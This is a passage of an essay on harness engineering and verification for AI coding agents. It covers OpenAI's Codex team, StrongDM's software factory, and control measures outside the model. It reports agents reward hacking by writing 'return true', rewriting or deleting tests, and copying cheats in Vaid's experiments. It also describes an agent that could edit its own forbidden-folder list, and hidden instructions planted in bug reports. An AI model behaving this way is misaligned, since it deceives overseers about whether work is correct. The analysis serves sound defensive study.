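Lopopolo writes that companies usually put off this kind of architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. His team split the application into about 500 packages for seven people, because each person directs many agents that would otherwise get in each other's way. Codex has a lot of freedom within the boundaries. For example, the team requires code to check the form of any outside data, such as confirming that an exchange rate is a number before using it in a multiplication, but Codex picks the library that does the checking.

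The next bottleneck was testing by hand. The team enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the application for every change, click through it, take screenshots, and read the logs and timings. An engineer can then ask for a startup time under 800 milliseconds, and the agent can measure it, change the code and measure again. When the agent works on a bug, it records one video of the failure and another after the fix. Some runs last more than six hours, often while the engineers sleep.

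Scheduled agents took over the Friday clean-up. The engineers turned their recurring complaints into rules, such as using a shared function instead of writing a new one for the same purpose. The agents search the code for violations, update the quality grades and open small pull requests, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo compares bad code to a high-interest loan that is best paid off in small, continuous amounts.

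### One rule, from a comment to an automatic check

Suppose an agent adds currency conversion to the invoice export, with code that requests exchange rates from an outside service. A reviewer comments that the request has no timeout, so if the service hangs, the export hangs too. The agent adds a ten-second timeout. That fixes this request, but another agent that hasn't seen the comment may later leave out a timeout somewhere else.

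The reviewer then asks the agent to update the team's reliability document to require a timeout on every network request. Lopopolo's team added this rule after a missing timeout set off an alert. Most agents that read the rule will follow it, but some will not open the document, and others will lose the rule when the harness summarizes a long conversation.

In the last step, the agent writes a linter rule that blocks any pull request containing a network request without a timeout. The error message might be:

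*Network request without a timeout, line 40. Use the shared function for requests and allow at most 10 seconds. See the reliability document.*

The harness adds this message to the prompt, so the agent receives the instructions when it needs them and they take up no space otherwise. Lopopolo's team deliberately writes its error messages to include such instructions. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a report on the consultancy's June retreat with Martin Fowler, offers some evidence from a single refactoring experiment that this helps. A linter's ordinary output led to fixes for fewer than half of the code's design flaws. Translating that output into step-by-step instructions raised the share to about 90%.

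An automatic check catches only what it is written to catch. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani imagines accidentally merging a pull request in which the agent has commented out a test. Osmani would respond by adding an instruction never to comment out tests but to "delete them or fix them", and then a check that searches each change for the usual ways of skipping a test. An agent could follow the instruction and pass the check by deleting a test it should have fixed.

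Rules can also apply where nobody meant them to. Uploading a year of invoices may reasonably take five minutes, but the ten-second rule would forbid it. When the Latent Space hosts raised this problem, Lopopolo replied that the team lets agents push back. Pushing back works when the rule is in a document or a review comment, but a linter blocks the change regardless, so somebody has to write an exception.

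### What an agent may do alone

The rules above are mainly about quality. A firm also has to decide what an agent may change, spend, merge and deploy without asking, because the damage it could do depends on these permissions.

Orbital's *Grading Ourselves Against the Harness Engineering Playbook* (2026) describes such limits at a software company. When a user reports a bug and a person labels the report for the agent, the agent reproduces the problem, fixes it and opens a pull request. Certain folders are off limits, and an automatic check enforces this every time the agent submits code. The agent can revise its work only a limited number of times and may ask the engineers at most two questions. Only a person can merge the pull request. Orbital also records in every commit how many tokens the agent used and roughly what they cost.

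At OpenAI, Codex often merges its own pull requests. A person still decides when to prepare a release and approves a short trial of the application before it goes out to users. The team can work this way because it ships a desktop application in separate versions. If a website deploys every change as soon as someone merges it, the merge is a person's last chance to stop a bad change.

Lopopolo defends having few obstacles to merging, arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but adds that the practice would be irresponsible in a team that produces less. I expect that whether it is responsible also depends on the kind of mistake.

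For example, a wrong label on a button takes one more pull request to fix, while a change that deletes customers' invoices may be impossible to undo.

Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat recommended matching an agent's autonomy to the risk and resisting a uniform policy. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a similar principle in the company's internal standard, which adds safeguards where a use of AI carries more risk. The accounting software company could set its permissions like this (the amounts are invented):

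| Change | Spending limit | Who merges | Who releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a help page | $5 | The agent, once the checks pass | Automatic |
| Add a column to the invoice export | $50 | The agent, after another agent's review | Automatic, to 5% of customers first |
| Change the password reset | $100 | An engineer | An engineer |
| Change how the database stores invoices | $200 | Two engineers | An engineer, after testing a backup |

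The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A single line could make password-reset links last 30 days instead of 30 minutes, while a rewrite of every help page would do little harm. It also makes sense for software to assign the risk category based on which files the agent touched, because an agent that classifies its own work could label a risky change as low-risk.

### Controls outside the model, and who can stop it

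Satya Nadella (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models the way they treat employees with access to important systems. Anyone capable who has such access can cause harm without being malicious, by making a mistake or falling under an attacker's control, and companies have spent decades learning to limit the damage. An attack on a coding agent could be as simple as a bug report with hidden instructions.

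Nadella's main demand is that the controls sit outside the model. He bases this on a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. If the accounting company kept its list of forbidden folders in a file that the agent could edit, the agent could remove the payments folder from the list and then change the payment code. To prevent this, the company has to store the list where the agent's account cannot change it.

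OpenAI's harness looks weaker by this standard. Codex writes the product, the configuration of the automatic checks and many of the review comments, and Lopopolo describes no separate approval for changes to the checks. That may be enough to keep code tidy, but it offers little protection against an agent that works around the rules. Nadella also wants no model to be responsible for verifying its own work, and he wants every meaningful action recorded in a form that people can read and nobody can alter.

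Nadella told a Sydney audience in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, 2026, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*). An agent that uses an engineer's login can do everything the engineer can, and its actions will be recorded under the engineer's name.

Nadella also writes that an authorized person should always be able to pause or shut down a model during a task. This is easy while an agent works on its own branch, since the team can throw the branch away. Stopping it halfway through converting a database could leave half the invoices in the old format, so the team also needs a way to reverse the conversion. A Latent Space host asked Lopopolo whether anyone on his team could stop everything, and he pointed to the human approval before each release. This approval can keep a bad version from reaching users, but it doesn't stop an agent that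 is already running.

Microsoft is also trying to influence how its models behave when they run into a limit. On September 14, 2026, it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, a 37-page document meant to guide its models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The draft ranks human control above finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A coding agent that followed the draft would report that it couldn't fix the export without touching a forbidden folder, rather than copy the forbidden code into a folder it was allowed to edit.

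Microsoft published the draft before using it in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would comply. Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the code covers only Microsoft's own models, not the others it hosts. Customers who use those other models need outside controls however well Microsoft's own models comply. Nadella similarly writes that, for any model, a provider's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility. This advice seems sound, although Microsoft sells security software and would profit if companies followed it.

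### How far the results carry over

OpenAI sells Codex, and Lopopolo's team develops products for the company's business platform for agents, so both gain if people believe that agents can maintain software. Böckeler (2026) raises this conflict of interest in *Harness Engineering* and notes that Lopopolo does not explain how the team verified that the product did what it should. Lopopolo does describe agents testing their fixes in the running application but gives no figures for bugs that reached users. The team also had no internal limits on its use of models, which few companies could afford.

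Later accounts report higher output, but their numbers differ. Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team went from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day in December to between five and ten in January. Tessl reports a rise from 3.5 to 70 per engineer per week. The weekly figure of 3.5 must be a mistake, because even seven engineers at that rate would have merged only about 540 pull requests in five months. A rate of 3.5 a day is 17.5 per five-day week, so if the 70 is right, output rose about fourfold, not twentyfold.

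The January increase came when the engineers returned from their holidays and began using a new model, GPT-5.2, having done no other work on the repository. Better models therefore account for part of the team's speed. This case suggests that a good harness and a better model add to each other's effect, although several groups at the Thoughtworks retreat thought the harness matters more than the model.

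Tessl also reports that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks, because Codex already had the team's accumulated rules. The engineers find it harder to keep up. They hold a 45-minute meeting every day to share what has changed, and Lopopolo once discovered only afterwards that a colleague had replaced the tool Codex used to operate the application.

All of this happened in a new codebase, and Lopopolo warns against assuming that it would work elsewhere without a similar investment. Böckeler doubts that adding a harness to an old, irregular codebase would always be worth the effort. She compares it to running a code-checking tool on such a codebase for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

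In Orbital's older codebase, merged pull requests per person rose from about three a week to six or seven between May and July 2026. In a newer codebase built around the harness, the recent average was about three times as high, though it varied widely from week to week. Orbital says every change had to pass the same checks as before, but agents now do most of the reviewing. The newer codebase has fewer contributors and a different mix of work, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Orbital also published these figures in a post advertising for engineers. Still, the doubling in the older codebase suggests that a harness can help with existing code, even if the gains are smaller than in a new product.

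Nobody yet knows how such a codebase holds up over many years, and Lopopolo lists this among the things his team is still learning. The harness may also deteriorate. Orbital admits that it cannot tell whether agents ever open a document it has added, and none of its nightly routines has a condition for ending it. At the Thoughtworks retreat, participants reported that shared instructions decay when nobody owns them, but they did not agree on who should own them. Some worried that a central harness team would repeat the old division between the people who wrote software and the people who ran it. Lopopolo's seven engineers share about six sets of instructions and can settle a dispute at their daily meeting, but a company with hundreds of teams has to decide who may change a rule that every agent follows.

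## Checking software that nobody reads line by line

In its first months, Lopopolo's team at OpenAI produced about 2,300 new lines of code per engineer per day. Review speed depends on the code, but at an assumed 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need nearly eight hours to read one engineer's daily output. At the team's January rate of five to ten pull requests a day, it would take 11 to 22 hours. A team in this position can either slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers or merge code that nobody has read.

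Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that conventional teams rarely faced this choice because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. The most common observation at Thoughtworks' June 2026 retreat was that agents now produce code, tests and specifications far faster than anyone can establish whether to trust them, so verification is the bottleneck.

Many teams seem to have stopped reading every change without ever deciding to. Osmani cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Faros AI sells to companies with this problem. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5%, and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. The second figure is an increase, not the share of changes that go unread.

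How much these teams lose is unclear. Several practitioners at the Thoughtworks retreat pointed out that nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects manual review catches.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. In July 2025 its co-founder and technology chief, Justin McCarthy, started a three-person team to find out how far agents could get without people working on the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) described the method the following February. Its two main rules are that people must not write code and must not review it, and it also sets a target for spending on tokens.

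In late 2024, McCarthy had noticed that long agent runs began to make programs more correct with a new version of Claude 3.5. Before then, an agent that worked on a program for a long time added mistakes faster than it removed them, until the program collapsed. A factory depends on this improvement, because running an agent in a loop only helps if each round fixes more than it breaks.

The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which makes a function return "true" whatever its input. If a test checks that the password-reset page accepts a fresh link, this function passes, even though it also accepts expired and forged links. Passing a check without doing what it is supposed to measure is called reward hacking. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem if the agent can edit them, because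 it can rewrite a test to match faulty code.

McCarthy's team replaced tests with what it calls scenarios. A scenario is a user's story from beginning to end, and the team often stores it outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't see it. For a product like StrongDM's, a scenario might follow a new finance employee who asks for access to the accounts, gets it when a manager approves, and loses it on the day they leave the company. An AI model then judges whether the result would have satisfied the user. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) traces the idea to scenario testing, which Cem Kaner described in 2003. Hiding the scenarios also resembles the machine learning practice of holding back part of the data to test whether a model has learned something general or only memorized its examples. Willison compares hiding the scenarios to hiring an outside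 team of testers, which is expensive but works very well.

The factory starts from a "seed", which can be a specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, agents then build the software, run it in conditions as close to real use as possible, and feed some of the output back in. The loop continues until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

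Testing under realistic conditions was hard because the product works with other companies' services, such as Okta for logins, Jira for tracking tasks and Slack for messages. These services limit how many requests a customer can send, and some failures are too dangerous to cause in a live system. So the team had agents build working copies of six services, including three from Google. With the copies, it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

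Willison, who visited in October 2025, understood that the team gave its agents a service's full public documentation and had them write an imitation that ran as a single program. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, later said he wanted them to work with the most popular libraries that outside developers use to connect to a service like Slack, without any changes to the libraries. This is a useful safeguard because the libraries come from people who use the real service. If agents build both the product and the copy from the same documentation, they can misread it the same way both times, and the product will then work with the copy but fail with the real service.

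Other companies now work in similar ways, though often less strictly. Amazon's cloud division has released an official local copy of its services for testing. A large swarm of agents wrote it, with 29,684 commits in the first three weeks (Willison). *Strands Factory* (Meral, 2026) presents an open-source factory that reproduces reported bugs, fixes them and reviews the changes. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) describes an agent at the company Imprint that checks a project's goal and measurements, picks the next task and writes the code, but still asks people for review.

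The security company Delinea (2026) agreed on January 15 to buy StrongDM, three weeks before McCarthy published the method, and completed the purchase in March. Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico (2026), which makes physical security keys, announced a joint product for "AI Software Factories". It requires a person to give approval by signing with a key before an agent does something risky, such as putting new software into live use. This doesn't contradict McCarthy's rules, since a person can approve a release without reading the code, but it suggests that customers want a person somewhere in the process.

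McCarthy's essay gives no figures for bugs or security incidents, and the team does not appear to have published any since. The team has released some software, including a 32,000-line system for storing agents' conversations. Willison saw working demonstrations three months after the team started. This is good evidence that three people can build such a factory quickly, but there is much less evidence about how reliable its products are.

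### What a satisfaction score can show

McCarthy measures the results by what he calls satisfaction:

*satisfaction = observed runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs*

He uses a fraction because much of StrongDM's software contains AI models and can respond differently to the same request. If 294 of 300 runs go well, satisfaction is 98%. The score counts every failure equally, though, so it would be 98% whether the software sent a clumsy message in the six bad runs or let a former employee into the accounts.

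Software that passes every test can still fail in use. Suppose the invoice export passes all 300 independent scenarios it is tested on. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If customers export invoices 20,000 times a month, as many as 200 of those exports could still go wrong. To lower the limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 scenarios without a failure, which it could run in an hour or so with StrongDM's copies.

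The calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what customers do, and it doesn't measure how the software handles cases that no scenario covers. If no scenario includes an invoice in two currencies, the export could fail on every such invoice and still score 100%. Repeating scenarios adds little, and the team learns far less from 30 scenarios run ten times each than from 300 different ones.

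StrongDM's loop creates another difficulty because it runs until the hidden scenarios pass. Even if the agents never read those scenarios, they have revised the software many times in response to them, so it passes partly because it was selected for passing them. To apply the 1% limit, a team would need a set of scenarios that played no part in the loop, and could use that set only once.

The AI model that evaluates the runs also makes mistakes. If it misses half of all failures, a perfect score on 300 scenarios is consistent with a failure rate of about 2%.

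### Other layers of checks

Any single check has gaps, so people who want to stop reading code usually combine several. *How to Kill the Code Review* proposes five layers of checks and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up. Ankit Jain, who wrote it, runs Aviator, a company building a product to verify AI-written code.

Stacking checks helps only to the extent that they miss different bugs. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of bugs. If their misses are independent, 0.8% of bugs get through all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three miss the same bugs, 20% get through, as many as with one check.

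**Competing solutions.** Jain suggests giving the same task to three agents and keeping the best result, for example the one that passes the most checks or changes the fewest lines. This helps when one agent makes a careless mistake, but not when all three misread an ambiguous specification the same way. It can also favor cheating, because a solution that games the checks will usually score well on them. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of gaming the checks, the chance that at least one of the three does so is about 27%.

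**Fixed automatic checks.** An agent can't change the result of a test or a linter by arguing with it, but these checks catch only what someone thought to check for, and the agent may edit them. Osmani warns that an agent sometimes changes how a program behaves and then rewrites the test to match, and recommends reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) gives the example of someone asking an agent to let users log in through GitHub. The login page has room for only three services, so the agent removes one that customers were using. If it also updates the tests, every check passes.

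A team replacing an old system can use it as the standard for the new one. Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat described three steps. Engineers first record what the old system does with many inputs. They then analyze the code's possible paths mathematically, and finally run real business data through the new system and compare the results with the old system's. This can catch differences that nobody would have thought to test for, but it also preserves the old system's mistakes.

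**Mutation testing** checks whether the tests catch errors. A tool makes a small deliberate error in the code, such as changing a link's lifetime from 30 minutes to 31, and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they wouldn't catch the same error from an agent. This reveals tests that run the code without properly checking the result. It can't reveal missing features, because a tool can't introduce an error into code that doesn't exist. It can also miss the "return true" trick, because the narrow test fails when the tool changes "true" to "false", and the tool then reports that the test is good.

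**Adversarial agents.** In Jain's last layer, one agent writes the code, a second checks it and a third tries to break it. The first doesn't know what the second will look for, and the second can't change the code to make its own job easier. Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong* describes a trial of the first two roles. The team spent two days on a specification with 65 acceptance criteria, and an agent wrote about 6,000 lines from it. A second agent took six minutes to check the result and found that the code met 60 criteria, failed four and partly met one. Aviator estimates that a person would have needed hours. It doesn't report whether anyone checked the 60 passes, so we can't tell how many problems the second agent missed.

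**Staged release and monitoring.** A company can give a new version to a few customers first and watch for errors. If an export fails 1% of the time and 1,000 customers each try it once, it will fail for about ten of them, which is probably enough for someone to notice. Willison reports on a product named Spawn, whose agents change the live software every hour and read every error it produces. Monitoring can catch problems that nobody wrote a scenario for, but only if they leave a trace, and an export that silently omits refunds produces no error message. A staged release also can't protect the first customers if the new version leaks their invoices.

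Osmani built a small factory for a movie app and found that verification and retries can make tasks take two to four times as long. A feature that passed every check the first time took 7 minutes. Another, which failed checks twice and needed a decision from a person, took 56 minutes. Some of that time went into catching real problems and some was overhead.

### Why a reviewing agent may miss the same mistakes

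An agent that reviews code has often learned from much the same text as the agent that wrote it, and may be the same model. If the writing agent treats a payment service's amounts as dollars when they are in cents, the reviewing agent may make the same mistake. Both agents also work from the same specification, so both may miss a requirement that it omits. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* makes a similar point about StrongDM. A test written by another person is useful because that person brings different assumptions, and the assumptions differ less when one model writes both the code and the tests. Jain, who wants to end human review, also warns that a second agent has the same blind spots.

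Different tools find different things. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged in the code, 93.4% were flagged by just one of the four, and none by all four. Osmani concludes that a team gains more from two reviewers of different design than from several copies of one. That seems right, but so little overlap is also a little worrying, because there may be many more problems that none of them found. Some of the flags may also have been false alarms.

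One team at the Thoughtworks retreat combined linters with a panel of three models, and the share of changes accepted for merging on the first attempt rose from roughly 60% to 80%. It would be more useful to know how many of the accepted changes later caused problems.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents in a factory also read one another's work, so a shortcut that one of them finds can become an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and predictions before each experiment but did not publish them in advance.

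Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, as if a calculator test expected 2 + 2 to equal 5. Correct code always failed this test. Agents were told not to treat the test's inputs as a special case, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent either submitted correct code that failed the faulty test or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that treated the test's inputs as a special case, like a calculator that answers 5 for 2 + 2 but adds everything else correctly.

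In the team experiments, agents could open a file with the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. The table shows some results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. The results come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
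|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabeled cheat, and a teammate's warning in the team chat | 20% |
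| An accepted cheat, and the same warning | 82% |

The agents in the second row had no cheat to copy, but one accurate sentence about how the system accepts work led many of them to break an explicit rule. The acceptance label also had a strong effect of its own. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when it was labeled as rejected in the record.

The AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat later cheated too. Rejecting a cheat is therefore not enough if the code stays where other agents can read it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing the code would stop the cheating from spreading.

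Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent saw the work of six neighbors, with no label marking any of it as accepted. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

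Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of agents that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be a simple precaution.

The models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so this result doesn't make one company's models a safe choice.

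These rates are much higher than a team should expect in ordinary work, because every problem had a test that code could pass only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Something similar happened without planting in a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, where one agent found a weakness in the program that graded mathematical proofs, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, and agents that looked there for good technique found fraudulent proofs instead.

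A codebase is also a shared library of accepted work, and Lopopolo's team had already found that Codex copies bad patterns from existing code. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, much as StrongDM does with its scenarios. Vaid also recommends that an honest agent's warning reach the team before the system accepts the work, because warnings helped much less after that.

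### The dispute over dropping human review

Jain argues that human review was failing even before agents. Pull requests waited for days, and busy reviewers skimmed 500-line changes and approved them. A veteran engineer told him that line-by-line review became standard only around 2012 to 2014, and teams had shipped software for decades without it. Jain wants people to review specifications, limits and acceptance criteria before an agent starts, because the important decisions have already been made by the time the code exists.

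He has since changed part of this argument. In a conference talk also titled *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain (2026) said that he had overlooked the second purpose of review, which is to maintain a team's shared understanding. Reviewers explain design choices, teach junior colleagues and argue about architecture. He also acknowledged that a specification can't contain decisions that only come up during the work. Engineers make many of those while talking to the agent, and then throw the conversation away. Jain now advises teams to keep these conversations, and to go through their last 1,000 review comments and turn recurring ones into automatic checks. He also advised the audience, on one of his slides, not to "kill review on day one".

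Osmani's experience shows why this second purpose matters. Osmani merged an agent's code for marking favorites in an app after the tests passed. A few days later, Osmani went back to adjust the code and couldn't explain how it worked. The feature had a small visual fault, but the bigger problem was having to study one's own project before changing it.

Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* objects that calls to end review come from teams with new codebases, where nobody is teaching anyone, and from vendors selling a replacement. Both descriptions fit the best-known examples fairly well. Osmani mentions Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who merges around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading them. Chen writes detailed plans, has built an automatic gate that the code must pass, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. But he works alone, without an old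 system to maintain or colleagues who need to understand the code.

Simon Willison has gradually come to read less of the code that agents write. In October 2025, Willison (2025) suspected that knowing when not to review closely was becoming a key skill, and found this "deeply uncomfortable". After StrongDM published its method, he was impressed by the copied services but surprised that anyone would build security software this way, and asked how a team can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. By May 2026 he no longer read every line even of production software, according to Random Chaos' *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, a summary of one of his posts. He compared an agent to another team in the same company, whose service people use without reading the code unless something breaks.

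Willison also sees a danger in this, which he calls the normalization of deviance. Each time unread code turns out to be right, he is more likely to trust the next piece, and he may eventually trust one that is wrong. By the same calculation as for scenarios, a hundred unread changes in a row without a problem are still consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

I think the case against reading every line is now strong for most software, mainly because people can't read code as fast as agents write it. The case for reading no code is much weaker. Its evidence comes from a few small teams that have published little about their failures, and it is weakest for software like StrongDM's, where one mistake can let an intruder in. Osmani's position seems more reasonable. In it, machines check everything, and people read the code where a mistake would do serious harm. The drawback is that someone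 has to know in advance which code that is.

### Who is responsible for unreviewed code

When another team's service fails, that team has to explain the failure and fix it. An agent can't do this in any sense that matters to a customer. Stanford Law School's article on StrongDM asks who would be liable if an access system failed because of an error that no person had seen: the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. The article finds no clear answer, because product liability, professional licensing and warranties all developed for software that people had looked at.

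Honest disclosure wouldn't help customers much either. A seller could say that agents wrote the product, that other agents tested it on copies of the customer's services, and that the satisfaction score was above the seller's threshold. The customer couldn't judge this, since no industry standard defines a sufficient score and no audit method covers such tests.

Software companies have long sold their products "as is" and limited what they owe if something breaks, and they now use the same contract wording for products that no person has reviewed. The article describes a possible new kind of warranty, tied to satisfaction scores or to how closely the copied services match the real ones. Nobody offers one yet. Insurers have no data to price it, and investors might object to a company taking on liability that its competitors disclaim.

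The article goes further and predicts that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. This seems too strong, because people and agents can still read the code after a failure. But finding and fixing the fault would take longer than in code that somebody knew well, and engineers who have not read code for years may be worse at it.

Companies usually hold a person responsible. Osmani says that whoever merges a change owns it, because a company can't call a model at three in the morning. Aviator reports that this was the most popular objection to Jain's original essay. Jain replied that the person who prompted the agent is accountable today, but this is inappropriate and can't last as the volume of code grows. He would rather build accountability into the limits and acceptance criteria, but admits the question is unresolved.

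The product from Yubico and Delinea records who approved an action, with a signature that software can't forge. The signature wouldn't show that the person understood the change, and someone who signs 40 changes a day probably won't understand them.

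## Whether more code becomes more finished software

A team that uses coding agents may produce more code without its customers noticing any difference. Researchers have measured the agents' output at several stages between writing code and delivering software to customers, and the gains tend to be smaller at later stages.

### Four measures of output

Software output can be measured in four ways, each of which can rise without the next: the amount of code, in lines or pull requests; the number of tasks completed; the number of versions released to users; and the value users get from the software.

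For the invoice export, an agent might write 2,000 lines where an engineer would have written 400, or split one change into five pull requests. Either way, the team has completed one task. The team could also complete twice as many tasks and still release one version a month, because the person who tests each version has no more time than before. Or it could release a version every day with new export formats that no customer uses.

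Time saved can also overstate the value AI adds. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI models can do, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than they could by hand. The large gain in speed adds little value, because the dashboard matters so little to the project that the researcher wouldn't have built it without AI.

### Amdahl's law

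Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. It is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was thinking about computers that divide a calculation among several processors. If a share *p* of the total time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

*overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours from idea to release, of which coding takes 30. If agents make coding ten times faster, it takes 3 hours. The total falls to 73 hours, and the whole process becomes 1.37 times faster. Even if coding took no time, 70 hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 1.43 times.

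The other stages may change too. In this invented example, "other work" includes deciding what to build, designing it and releasing it.

| What changes | Coding | Review | Testing | Other work | Total hours | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Coding is ten times faster | 3 | 15 | 20 | 35 | 73 | 1.37 |
| Same, but review takes twice as long | 3 | 30 | 20 | 35 | 88 | 1.14 |
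| Same, but review takes three times as long | 3 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 103 | 0.97 |
| Coding and testing are both ten times faster | 3 | 15 | 2 | 35 | 55 | 1.82 |
| Same, but review takes twice as long | 3 | 30 | 2 | 35 | 70 | 1.43 |

If review takes three times as long, the team is slower than it was without agents. In the last row, half of the remaining time goes to deciding, designing and releasing. Some teams at the June retreat that Thoughtworks reported on had noticed something similar. They measure the time spent producing code separately from the time spent waiting for a decision. Their developers produced far more than before, but features still took as long from start to finish because the teams were now waiting for decisions and clear specifications.

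Coding's share of development time varies between companies, and the blogger Dubach puts it at 25% to 35%. At those shares, doubling the speed of coding would make the whole process only 14% to 21% faster. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI estimates that it achieved a tenfold speedup overall. By the same formula, that would require at least 90% of the original work to have become faster, including much more than the coding.

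Amdahl's law describes how long one feature takes. The number of features a team finishes depends more on its slowest stage. If the engineers can review 20 changes a week and the agents write 200, the team still finishes 20, and the review queue grows by 180 each week.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these stages for the same developers. They followed more than 100,000 people on GitHub, combining public records with confidential data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on who used Copilot tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Interactive agents" are agents that a developer supervises in real time.

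| Weekly output | Autocomplete, adopted in 2022 | Interactive agents, adopted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

People often quote a different pair of numbers from the study's abstract, 180% more commits and 30% more releases. Both add up the effects of successive tools. The 180% includes commits by agents that work unattended, but the 30% includes no separate figure for those agents because, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, they can't release software directly. The column for interactive agents is a fairer comparison and shows much the same gap.

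Dubey (2026), in *Developer's Job When AI Agents Write the Code*, quotes what appears to be a later version of the abstract, which covers more than 500,000 developers and reports 240% more commits and 80% more projects. The gap between the two increases is still large.

People may adopt a tool just before a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so busy periods alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 109%.

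The percentages are also averages over developers, and less active developers had larger increases. Commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter and by 62% in the most active. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

The figure for releases is the least certain. It covers only developers who had released something in the 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. This leaves out anyone who published a first program thanks to an agent. The figure also varies by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, but hardly at all among those who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent. These groups may differ in skill, so the figures don't show which tool is best.

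Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose the previous stage's output grows by a factor *G* and human effort stays the same. With the values they fitted, the next stage's output grows by this factor:

*(0.75 ÷ G³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)*

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives factors of 1.54 for files (measured 1.51), 1.30 for commits (measured 1.36), 1.19 for pull requests (measured 1.11), 1.13 for projects (measured 1.14) and 1.09 for releases (measured 1.10).

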